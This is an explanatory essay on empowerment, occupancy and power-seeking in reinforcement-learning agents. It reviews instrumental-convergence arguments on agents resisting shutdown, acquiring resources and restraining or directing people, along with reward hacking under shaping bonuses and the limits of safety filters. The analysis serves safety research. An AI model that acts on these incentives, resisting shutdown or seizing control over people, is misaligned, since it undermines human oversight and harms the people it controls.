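The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is in its current state. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is after the agent acts. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ is the discount factor.

An agent in an open cell of the grid has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment even if it stands still forever. An occupancy-seeker with β set to zero and α set to one earns 2.32 bits per step only if it chooses among the five actions at random. In a room with five buttons that do nothing, the empowerment-seeker has zero bits because its choices have no effect. The occupancy-seeker can still earn 2.32 bits per step there by pressing the buttons at random, since its reward depends on the variety of its actions and not on their results.

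The occupancy-seeker also values future variety, so it doesn't just act at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used energy, and an agent without energy could no longer move. The occupancy-seeker wandered through all four rooms when its energy was high and headed almost straight for food when it was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved purely at random soon ran out of energy.

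*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as reversing the usual picture of rational behaviour. The agent uses rewarding states to keep exploring, rather than exploring to find rewards, so food and survival are instrumental goals for it.

The second term can bring back a version of the noisy-TV problem. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made movement in one room random, agents with a positive β were drawn to the room or avoided it, depending on how much they valued the future.

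*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) directly compared occupancy-seeking and empowerment-seeking agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. Occupancy-seekers kept switching between the two sources, while empowerment-seekers mostly stayed around one, where they had more control. Moreno-Bote helped develop the occupancy principle, and the world has only 25 cells, so the comparison illustrates how the two motives differ but is not an independent test of which is better.

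An occupancy-seeker would be harder to live with than an empowerment-seeker in one respect, because it has a reason to use its options now and then. An empowerment-seeker might be content just to have them, for example by holding the key to the medicine cabinet.

### Merrick's power motive

Merrick's three motives, power, affiliation and achievement, differ in their incentive curve, which is how strongly a goal attracts the agent given the size of its reward. Larger rewards make a goal more attractive to an agent motivated by power and less attractive to one motivated by affiliation. An agent motivated by achievement is most attracted to goals with moderate rewards, assuming that harder goals bring larger rewards.

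A simplified curve shows what these preferences imply when agents meet. Let Ω be the payoff that an agent likes best, and let a payoff V have the perceived value

4 − |V − Ω|

Now let two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice:

| Outcome for the agent | Points | Value to a power-motivated agent (Ω = 4) | Value to an achievement-motivated agent (Ω = 2.5) | Value to an affiliation-motivated agent (Ω = 1) |
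|---|---|---|---|---|
| It defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Whatever the other agent does, the power-motivated agent does better by defecting and the affiliation-motivated agent does better by cooperating. The achievement-motivated agent does best by matching the other agent's choice.

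When a power-motivated agent plays an affiliation-motivated one, the power-motivated agent gets four points and the other gets one, and each gets its favourite outcome. The power motive is an advantage only while there are others to exploit, because agents in a population made up only of power-motivated agents earn two points each per game, while those in a population of affiliation-motivated agents earn three.

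The power-motivated agent's perceived values are identical to the points, so in this game it is an ordinary reward-maximiser. It exploits others because exploitation earns the most points. If the designer made mutual cooperation earn the most, the same agent would be motivated to cooperate.

### From control over things to control over others

The definition of empowerment doesn't mention other agents. They affect it all the same, because they can change what the agent's actions lead to.

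Suppose a robot can go through a door or stay where it is. If the door is always open, the robot has one bit of empowerment. If a person closes the door at random half the time, just before the robot gets there, the robot's empowerment drops to 0.32 bits. It can regain the other 0.68 bits by locking the person out, wedging the door open, or finding another room.

A person who obeys the robot has the opposite effect. If the robot can send someone to any of four rooms and see that they have gone there, while still choosing whether to use the door itself, it can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes instead of two, and its empowerment rises from one bit to three. A person who ignores the robot and wanders about without getting in its way adds nothing to its empowerment. So the robot gets more reward around people who obey it than around people who make up their own minds.

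An agent that seeks control over its surroundings can therefore come to seek control over other agents, for two reasons. Others may interfere with what it can do, so it has a reason to avoid, exclude or restrain them. They may also respond reliably to its actions in ways it can observe, which gives it a reason to direct them.

Simulations with several agents show that the outcome also depends on the setting. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy in which every agent maximised its own empowerment. In some settings, one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost some, while in others all the agents ended up with high empowerment. When agents could sense only how many others were nearby, they gathered in loose structures that kept others within sensing range but left room to move. Salge and colleagues also mention a finding that unpredictable agents act as noise and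 lower the empowerment of those around them, which can lead an empowerment-seeking agent to stay away from them.

Agents can also affect each other without meeting. The climbing agent's staircase would help a second climber at once. But when Salge and colleagues calculated what an agent with a different body could do in the finished world, the staircases offered it less than they offered the climber. An agent that rearranges a house to suit its own wheels and arms might do the same to the people who live there, though it has no motive concerning them. (A designer can instead reward a robot for *people's* empowerment, which raises problems of its own.)

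Limiting what the calculation includes removes only part of the incentive. If the robot's empowerment counts only its own location, as in the block world, the robot gains nothing by sending people to other rooms. But a person who closes the door still reduces the robot's empowerment by 0.68 bits.

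## Do agents seek power without being given a drive for it?

A robot that gets no reward for empowerment may still wedge a door open if something it needs is on the other side. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these are useful for many final goals. If gaining power is one of them, leaving it out of the reward function won't stop an agent from seeking it.

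### The argument, premise by premise

In an early paper on this question, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives". These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources.

Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that a robot that wants to play good chess can't play if it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to resources. Most goals require matter, energy or computation, and more of them usually allows a better result.

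The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in more general terms. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that some means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal, and how well it achieves that goal depends partly on what it can do later.
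2. Some means, such as staying in operation or holding more resources, help with most goals in most situations.
3. The agent can work this out, and it chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
4. No cost, and nothing else the agent values, outweighs the benefit.
5. So the agent will probably pursue those means, even though nobody rewarded it for having them.

Omohundro allows for the fourth premise when he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A further assumption is that intelligence doesn't by itself produce good values. Bostrom defends this as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

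Bostrom lists five convergent means: survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He also gives exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Better reasoning isn't always worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

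Bostrom also objects to the word "drive". Most people have good reason to file a tax return, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An empowerment reward is a drive in the ordinary sense, while the chess robot's reason to stay on is more like people's reason to file a tax return.

### Measuring power with four end states

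Alexander Turner and others turned the second premise into mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V* is the maximum discounted reward an agent could collect under R starting from state s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, POWER is the reward per step that an agent could get from here on, averaged over the goals it might have. Researchers use POWER as a measure, and the agent gets no reward for it.

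Suppose a robot stands in a hall. If it turns left, someone switches it off for good. If it turns right, it enters a corridor, and one step later it has to choose one of three rooms and stay there forever. Each state, including being off, gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

A robot that is off receives the same reward forever. That reward is a single draw, which averages 0.5, so the POWER of being off is 0.5. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the POWER of the corridor is 0.75.

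When γ is close to 1, the single step in the corridor hardly matters, so the robot should go to the end state with the highest permanent reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so turning right is optimal with probability 3/4. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as the rewards are all drawn from it independently.

For uniform rewards, the probability is 0.5 + 0.25γ, where γ is the discount factor. It is 0.7475 when γ is 0.99 and 0.625 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, the robot only compares being off with standing in the corridor, and the probability is 0.5. So in this example, only an agent that cares about later rewards has a reason to keep its options open.

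### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues' theorems don't depend on uniform or independent rewards. If a reward function makes the robot prefer to be off, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the first room means the robot should turn right. For instance, if being off gives 0.9 and the rooms give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the swap makes the first room worth 0.9, more than any other option.

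Every reward function that favours being off has a partner of this kind, but the reverse isn't true. Of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states, six give the 0.9 to being off and the other 18 give it to one of the rooms.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the path with more options as favour the other path. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

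The conditions are fairly demanding:

- The futures on the larger side must contain a copy of those on the smaller side. In other words, swapping pairs of states must turn every future on the smaller side into one on the larger side. Irregular randomness in the world can ruin the match.
- The agent must not be able to reach the same futures by some other route.
- The world must have a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and the agent must follow an optimal policy.

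One version of the theorem holds at every discount factor, but it requires the two sides to match step by step. The robot's hall doesn't qualify, because the left side has nothing that corresponds to the corridor. The version that covers the hall assumes the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and so ignores anything temporary.

That version applies to many familiar environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few resemble the game's actual scoring. The same tendency can also lead to good behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures.

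Optimal agents don't always choose the state with more POWER, though. Suppose the robot can take a long route that leads to rooms 1, 2 and 3 or a shortcut that leads only to rooms 1 and 2. With uniformly distributed rewards and almost no discounting, the long route has a POWER of 0.75 and the shortcut about 0.67. But the shortcut reaches the best room sooner unless that room is room 3, so the long route is optimal only a third of the time.

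### Trained agents aren't optimal agents

One objection is that real agents rarely follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and show that it can make POWER misleading. For example, some choice of lottery ticket would win, so by their definition anyone buying a ticket has the power to win the lottery. They suggest an alternative measure that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this measure, an agent may seek power in a different place from where the original theory predicts, because it ignores options it has almost no chance of discovering.

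Two later papers try to drop the assumption that agents act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, argue that agents tend to seek power as long as they are *retargetable*, meaning that a change in their goal redirects their behaviour. Suppose the robot in the hall makes mistakes, ending up in the best of the four end states 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. Averaged over the 24 assignments of rewards, it ends up off in 25% of cases, as often as a robot that makes no mistakes. The argument doesn't apply to a robot that turns left whatever its rewards, because that robot isn't retargetable.

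In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards and then meets a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. If training didn't determine how the agent should value the states in that situation, many different goals fit the rewards equally well. Krakovna and Kramar prove that in this case, under simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

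This models the worry better because it covers only the goals that training might plausibly produce, rather than all possible goals. But it still requires an assumption about which of those goals training is more likely to produce.

### Does counting reward functions predict anything?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that agents seek power without being given a drive for it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep.

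Suppose Dreamland, on the left, has ten states and the robot in the hall can stay in any of them. There are three permanent states on the right, so with independent rewards and little discounting, turning left is optimal with probability 10/13, or about 77%. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most agents harmless by adding extra states.

One could reply that the ten ways of counting sheep should be treated as one state, because a sensible agent would see them as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it undermines the original argument. If ten states can be treated as one, we can't predict much about which side the agent will choose from the number of states on each side.

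He also asks why permuted reward functions should matter to an agent that doesn't have them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could, in principle, have had the opposite preference. Since there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, most permutations of that person's values would favour harming her. This doesn't mean the person turned out helpful by luck, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random. The same is true of training in artificial agents.

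This is a convincing objection to reading 3/4 as a forecast, because the four end states were equally likely to be best only by assumption. Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that many ordinary goals give an agent a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no humanlike instincts. If designers want it to accept being switched off, its training has to make it do so.

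### Is it power that converges?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options but denies that this amounts to a reason to disempower people. Disempowering them might even remove options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

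Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. A chess robot that has stopped caring about chess isn't failing to serve any goal it still has.

Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, it is useful whatever your ends are.

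Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to meet this challenge by defining power without mentioning the agent's ends. In his definition, one position gives an agent more power than a second position if it lets the agent bring about everything the second does, and more. (Strictly, he compares sets of probability distributions over outcomes.) He then considers a "random agent", whose preferences are unknown except that it prefers some outcomes to others.

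Suppose a robot can go straight to room 1 or enter a corridor that leads to rooms 1, 2 and 3. It cares only about which room it ends up in, and each room is equally likely to be its favorite. Two times out of three, its favorite is room 2 or 3, so it enters the corridor. If its favorite is room 1, both choices are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall, it enters the corridor with probability 5/6.

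The robot may even accept some danger to reach the extra rooms. Suppose it values room 1 at 0.4 and the best room at 0.8, but the corridor might collapse and leave it with nothing. Entering the corridor has the higher expected value as long as the chance of collapse is below 50%.

Tarsney shows that a random agent is almost certain to choose a position that extends what it can do "in every direction". He argues that extra money, energy or computing power can come close to extending an agent's options this way. Survival also roughly fits this description, because an agent that is still running can usually get the same result as being off by doing nothing.

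But few real choices look like this, as Tarsney admits. Most open up some possibilities and close off others. If one path leads to rooms 1 and 2 and another to rooms 2, 3 and 4, neither set includes the other, so this notion of power doesn't rank them. Tarsney argues that no convergent notion of power can rank every pair of options. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. That exception makes sense, because an agent that can do almost anything has given up very few possibilities. It is also worrying, because people would have the most trouble stopping these agents.

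### Wanting power and wanting it badly enough

None of these results shows how much power an agent will seek. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the arguments for catastrophe depend on the last claim but don't establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors.

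These examples all involve agents that care about several things. Whether an artificial agent does depends on its training. Thorstad argues that language models already have a good understanding of morality, and he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is some evidence that the model wouldn't interpret a badly worded goal in the crudest way, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it stood to gain from acting differently.

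Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check the count. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 0.09 and the third 0.009. If there is no penalty for checking, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each check carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 percentage points, it stops after two. So one practical way to limit instrumental power-seeking is to penalise the agent's actions.

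### Telling the two kinds apart

A robot with an empowerment reward and a robot that wants to reach one of the three rooms would both turn right in the hall. Either might block a person who tried to switch it off. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the circumstances and see what each robot does next:

| Test | Empowerment is part of the reward | Power only serves the task |
|---|---|---|
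| The task is finished | The agent keeps gaining or guarding control | It stops, if continuing costs anything |
| The task changes | It seeks much the same control as before | It seeks whatever the new task needs |
| More power wouldn't help | It seeks power anyway | It doesn't bother |

In the second test, the robot in the hall has a task for which being off is best, such as saving as much electricity as possible. A robot driven only by its task now turns left. A robot driven only by empowerment still turns right, because the corridor gives it a choice of three outcomes (1.58 bits) and being off leaves it no choice.

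The third test gives the robot the task of going to room 1, with a choice between the long way and the shortcut. If the robot seeks power only to complete its task, it takes the shortcut. If it seeks empowerment and looks far enough ahead, it takes the long way for the sake of a third room it has no use for. Bostrom's account supports this test, since he sees no general reason for an agent to seek abilities that are useless to it.

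The tests can wrongly detect a drive for power or miss one. The paperclip agent would fail the first test although it has no such drive. An agent with Merrick's power motive might pass the second, because that motive follows the payoff wherever the designer puts it. An agent that expects further tasks may collect keys it doesn't need now, so the third test is fair only if the observer convinces the agent that the extra power won't be useful later.

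The two kinds of power-seeking look most alike when the task has no end. A robot whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible never finishes, so more computing power is always useful to it. If someone changes its goal to designing as many bridges as possible, it still seeks computing power. On all three tests, it would behave as if it had a built-in drive for power. The test most likely to reveal the difference is to offer the robot a form of control that doesn't help with theorems or bridges, such as a television remote, and see whether it makes an effort to get it.

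Agents that combine a task reward with an empowerment reward are harder to classify. If the weight on empowerment is small, the robot may take the long way only when it loses little task reward by doing so, so a single trial isn't enough to classify it. The observer would have to vary how much task reward is lost on the detour and find the point at which the robot switches routes.

Training can also turn power-seeking as a means into power-seeking for its own sake, because an agent may come to value whatever reliably accompanied its reward. If it was reliably rewarded while holding resources, it could keep collecting them after they stopped being useful. On all three tests, it would behave like an agent with a built-in drive for power, even though its designers never rewarded power.

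## Does adding an intrinsic reward change what the agent finally does?

Designers usually add an intrinsic reward to help an agent learn its task, and want the reward to stop affecting behaviour after that. Whether it stops depends on the form of the reward. Some bonuses don't change the trained agent's best behaviour, but others permanently lead the agent to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

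### A robot that never finishes

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for going through a door, which ends the episode (one run of the task). With a discount factor of 0.95, each step of delay reduces the value of that point by 5%.

If the robot also gets a constant bonus of 0.1 for every step it spends in the room, waiting one more step gains 0.1 and lowers the discounted value of finishing by 0.05. The same is true at every later step, so the robot never goes through the door. Waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 points, against 1 for finishing at once.

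If the bonus is instead 0.1/√n, where n counts the steps spent in the room, it falls from 0.1 to 0.071, 0.058 and then 0.05. By the fourth step, the bonus only equals what the robot loses by delaying, so the robot gains nothing more by waiting and finishes.

If the count carries over to the next episode, the robot goes straight to the door from then on. If the designer resets the count, the robot wastes at least three steps in every episode, no matter how long it trains. A robot with a higher discount factor is easier to distract because delay reduces its return less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step of delay reduces the return by only 0.01, and the bonus doesn't fall that low until the hundredth step. A noisy TV can keep a novelty bonus high indefinitely.

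### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that can't displace the task. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential rises towards the door, from 0.4 at one spot to 0.6 at the next. A step forward earns 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.17, and a step back earns 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.22, so the robot can't gain reward by pacing back and forth. Shaping rewards without this property can lead to very bad behaviour. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

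To see why potential-based rewards can't mislead the robot in the long run, add them up along a path with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The robot can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose its starting state. The other term shrinks to zero if the robot runs forever. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero, or the robot could gain by choosing where and when to stop. Every path then gets the same total added reward, so the best policy for the task is still the best policy overall.

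Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy. Some tasks allow other kinds without this risk. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses an idealised task in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence. Getting more of the sequence right never lowers the total novelty bonus, so the bonus and the task favour the same behaviour. When the task rewards every correct symbol, this holds for any weight on the bonus.

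Ordinary intrinsic rewards don't have the potential-based form. A potential is a fixed number for each state, but a novelty bonus depends on the agent's history and isn't subtracted when the agent leaves the state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that bonuses based on visit counts, prediction error or RND can change which policy is best.

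### Paying the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple way to make most intrinsic rewards cancel out over an episode. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when the method subtracts all the bonuses collected so far, adjusted for discounting.

In the door example, a robot that waits three steps collects bonuses of 0.1, 0.071 and 0.058, then loses 0.256 when it goes through the door. The deduction is larger than the sum of the bonuses because it comes later and is discounted more. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the deduction cancel exactly. The robot ends up with 0.857 points for waiting, compared with 1 for finishing at once.

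Forbes and colleagues argue that bonuses can help even if they always cancel, because the deduction comes so late that the agent explores for a long time before learning that the bonuses are worthless. But a large deduction at the end of an episode can also teach the agent that the places it reaches late are bad, when those are often the places it should explore. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step.

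They tested the method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), on an eight-by-eight grid where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was inversely proportional to the number of visits in the current episode. With the largest bonus, the results were:

| Reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode afterwards |
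|---|---|---|
| Task only | Never | – |
| Task and ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Task and PBIM | Never | – |
| Task and normalised PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

Unnormalised PBIM has the same theoretical guarantee as the normalised version, but the agent trained with it still didn't learn the task. The guarantee is about which policy is best, and an agent may never find it. When the bonus was much smaller and discounting was stronger, the agent with the ordinary bonus learned fastest and the agent without a bonus ended up with the shortest routes, so the correction isn't always worth making.

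The proof assumes that the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. Forbes and colleagues name empowerment, an important drive for control, as the main exception, so the method doesn't cover it.

PBIM also has trouble with long episodes. With a constant bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the deduction is about 336 points after 100 steps and a 23-digit number after 1,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* by Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), PBIM agents never scored a point on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Generalised reward matching, a broader method that can take each bonus back after a short delay, also did worse than an ordinary RND bonus.

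The same paper proposes a replacement called ADOPS, which uses running estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse than average for the task but the bonus would make it attractive anyway, ADOPS cuts the bonus just enough to prevent that. It can also raise the bonus for an action that is good for the task. A version that gradually introduced these corrections did significantly better than plain RND over 20 runs. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate, but early in training they usually aren't.

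### Rewarding what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that taking back all bonuses at the end of an episode ignores the fact that what the agent learned is still useful in the next one. As an alternative, they analyse learning as a *Bayes-adaptive* decision problem, in which the agent is uncertain which world it is in and its "state" includes everything it has observed so far.

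The value of such a state has two parts. The *value of opportunity* is how good the agent's current situation would be if it had learned nothing. The *value of information* is how much its experience adds to that. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search, while watching static has none, no matter how large the prediction errors are.

A potential φ can then depend on the agent's whole history h:

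F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

This form alone isn't enough for an ordinary learner, because its history continues from one episode to the next. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if φ never decreases and has an upper limit, the best policy under the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. Within an episode, the added terms cancel except for φ at the end, which the agent's choices barely affect once φ has almost stopped rising.

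They illustrate this with 100 levers, only one of which pays out. Let φ be the number of different levers the agent has tried, and let the discount factor be 0.9. If the agent has tried k levers, pulling an old one earns a bonus of −0.1k and pulling a new one earns 0.9 more. Once it has tried all 100, every pull earns −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever. In the experiment, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the one that pays out. Agents with a bonus for varying their recent choices kept switching between that lever and the others.

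A second experiment used Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Rewarding the car's distance from the bottom led to *reward hacking*, in which an agent settles on behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the task. Here, the agent avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't help the agent learn. A potential based on the *greatest* distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner, without reward hacking.

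Lidayan and colleagues conclude that count-based rewards and information gain fit their conditions naturally, but whether a particular bonus fits depends on its exact form. The number of different states visited has an upper limit in a finite world, whereas a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit to a state adds up to about 199 over 10,000 visits and keeps growing. Information gain measured as a fall in uncertainty doesn't fit exactly either, because new evidence can increase uncertainty. For example, an agent might be 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and give a 10% chance that it lands tails nine times in ten. If the coin then lands tails, both possibilities become equally likely, and the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to one bit.

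Prediction error and bonuses for random behaviour don't meet the conditions, because they depend on the latest observations or actions and can rise again at any time. This makes reward hacking possible. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting a prediction-error reward into two safe parts. The first uses the error of a fixed model as an ordinary potential. The second rewards the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which the agent couldn't keep raising forever by watching a television.

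The same trick should work for empowerment if the robot has a fixed map of how much empowerment each place offers, because the map could serve as Φ. The robot would then have no lasting reason to prefer control to its task, so the reward would be useless to a designer who wants the robot to keep seeking control.

A bonus that can't displace the task may still fail to produce useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a small world where every policy that maximises a count-based bonus over a long enough period skips the one action that inspects something unknown.

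### Fading, separating or constraining the bonus

Engineers often settle for methods with weaker guarantees or none. The simplest is to reduce the weight on the bonus to zero during training, after which the agent learns only from the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade on their own as the agent comes to understand its surroundings.

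With a fixed schedule, it is hard to choose when the bonus should end. Forbes and colleagues faded out an RND bonus over the first half of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent did well at first, but its performance dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. It apparently still needed the bonus to find any points.

Another option is to train one policy to explore and another to do the task. GowU, which trains its final policy only on the game's own score, shows that this can work very well. But the task policy can learn only from what the exploring policy finds.

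Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, also train two policies but add a constraint. The policy that receives the bonus must earn as much task reward as the policy trained on the task alone. Their algorithm, EIPO, maximises

(1 + α) · r_ext + r_int

and adjusts α as it goes. If the curious policy falls behind on the task, α rises and the task counts for more. If it does better than the task-only policy, α falls and the agent can explore more freely. In most games α rose over the course of training, but in some it fell towards the end, which a fixed schedule would have missed.

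On 61 Atari games, an ordinary RND bonus had a 49% chance of doing better than no bonus. EIPO had a 65% chance. Chen and colleagues also compared methods on the games where RND beats an agent with no bonus, scoring each method relative to that agent:

| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND bonus | 385 | 86–757 |
| RND bonus, task reward rescaled | 427 | 87–852 |
| RND bonus that fades | 384 | 84–753 |
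| Separate policies kept similar, no constraint | 1.5 | 1.1–2.1 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109–875 |

The intervals are so wide that the only clear difference is the failure of the unconstrained separate policies. EIPO helps in easy games while keeping the benefits of curiosity in hard ones. It satisfies its constraint only approximately, and its gains were less consistent when it used a different curiosity reward.

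Multi-objective learning keeps the agent's needs separate instead of adding them up. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested a method called C-MORE that maximises

−Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

where Vₖ is the expected future reward for need k and cₖ is its priority. Suppose energy has a priority of 5, curiosity has a priority of 0, and both values are currently zero. A small gain in energy then counts about 148 times as much as an equal gain in curiosity. Once the energy value reaches 5, they count equally. In a plain sum, by contrast, enough curiosity can compensate for any shortage of energy.

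Al-Husaini and Rolf ran both methods in two grid worlds, each with one or two needs besides curiosity. With a plain sum, the agent's first need was in deficit for 44% to 97% of steps. With C-MORE, it was in deficit for 1% to 10% of steps, and the agent explored about as well. The test used only one type of curiosity, and the plain sum might have done better with a smaller weight on curiosity. Still, the results show that a curious agent can neglect its other needs for much of the time it is learning.

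### Accidents during training

An intrinsic reward that preserves the best policy doesn't prevent accidents during training. A robot may break a vase to get the intrinsic reward, even if later deductions cancel all of that reward and the robot has learned to leave vases alone by the end of training.

In one experiment, Forbes and colleagues trained agents to walk along a cliff in a grid 50 squares long. The agent with normalised PBIM did better than the one without a bonus, but neither learned a stable route in the time available, and on average the agents explored for a while and then fell off. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't limit how often an agent falls before it has learned the best policy. C-MORE doesn't rule out early mistakes either, and Al-Husaini and Rolf attribute most of its remaining deficits to initial exploration.

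*Safe-exploration* methods restrict the agent while it is still learning. One approach measures damage separately from reward and limits the expected total. Curiosity rewards therefore can't offset harm, but accidents can still happen because the limit applies to an average. A limit of one broken vase per 100 episodes, for example, still allows an average of 100 broken vases over 10,000 episodes. An agent that has to learn from experience what causes damage will also have to cause some while learning.

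Another approach is to use a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks any that look dangerous. This can prevent even the first accident, if the filter detects the danger. If a robot heads for the stairs 1,000 times and the filter misses 1% of the attempts, the robot falls about ten times. Filtering is harder with a curious robot, because it seeks out situations it hasn't seen before, which may be new to the filter too.

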